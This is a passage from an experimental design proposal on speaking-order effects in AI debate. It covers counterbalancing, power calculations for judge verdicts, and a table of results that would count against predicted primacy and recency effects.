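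On every question, each stance should come last in exactly half of the debates, and so should each debater if the two are different models. Researchers should assign the stances themselves. To reverse the speaking order, they can swap the finished texts if the debate is simultaneous, but they have to generate a new debate if it is sequential. They should also vary the labels and the order in which the final question names the two sides.

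The experiment should use questions that either stance could win, because a small order effect rarely changes a one-sided verdict. Pilot judges could help select questions on which each stance wins between 40 and 60 percent of the time. They could also check that the simple and complex arguments are equally persuasive and that each turn contains only one point. The selection and checks have to be finished before the main experiment so that nobody can reclassify a debate to fit its result.

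The grid's primacy prediction depends on the judge having no initial belief to adjust. Asking judges for an opinion before the debate could create one, so the researchers should measure initial beliefs in a separate group.

### Sample size

Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a closing-debater win rate of 55 percent, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The number of independent verdicts they need is

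n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783

The 16 combinations would then require 12,528 verdicts from each kind of judge. If each person judged one debate for the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid for a 15-minute session, the human verdicts would cost about $56,000 before bonuses and fees. The longer debates would raise that cost.

Correcting for 16 separate tests would raise the requirement to about 1,440 verdicts per combination. Verdicts on the same question may also be correlated, because some questions could produce larger order effects than others. Sampling an AI judge eight times on one transcript gives a more precise estimate for that transcript, but the eight verdicts do not count as eight independent debates.

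A smaller study could start with the grid's most distinctive prediction, using short simultaneous debates with one final verdict and varying only complexity. If the closing debater won 45 percent of the simple debates and 55 percent of the complex ones, 392 verdicts in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Results that would count against the grid

The simultaneous debates are the fairest test of the grid because the closing debater has no rebuttal advantage. The grid doesn't predict the size of an order effect, so the researchers have to choose the smallest effect they care about. The table uses five percentage points, and its intervals are 95 percent confidence intervals for the closing debater's win rate.

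| Turns | Judgment | Arguments | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Every turn | Simple | Recency | Interval entirely below 55% |
| 6 | Every turn | Complex | Recency | Interval entirely below 55% |
| 6 | End only | Simple | Primacy | Interval entirely above 45% |
| 6 | End only | Complex | Recency | Interval entirely below 55% |
| 18 | Every turn | Simple | Force toward primacy | Later turns have as much pull as early ones |
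| 18 | Every turn | Complex | Force toward primacy | Later turns have as much pull as early ones |
| 18 | End only | Simple | Force toward primacy | Win rate clearly higher than in the matching 6-turn debates |
| 18 | End only | Complex | Force toward primacy | Win rate no lower than in the matching 6-turn debates |

With 783 verdicts and an observed win rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 46.5 to 53.5 percent. This result would be evidence against both a recency effect and a primacy effect of the chosen size. A win rate of 52 percent would be inconclusive.

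Long debates are harder to test with win rates alone, because declining sensitivity might only slow the growth of the closing debater's gain. If judges respond only at the end, a high win rate for the closing debater is therefore weaker evidence against the model's grid of predictions in long debates. Collecting judgments after every turn allows a more direct test, because researchers can calculate each turn's influence from the change in belief.

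The researchers could measure the rebuttal advantage by how much more often the closing debater wins in the sequential debates than in the matching simultaneous ones. Pooling the eight combinations for each turn style would give 6,264 verdicts per style, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. If the closing debater won more often only in the sequential debates, designers would have more reason to change who can answer whom than how they collect the judge's opinion.
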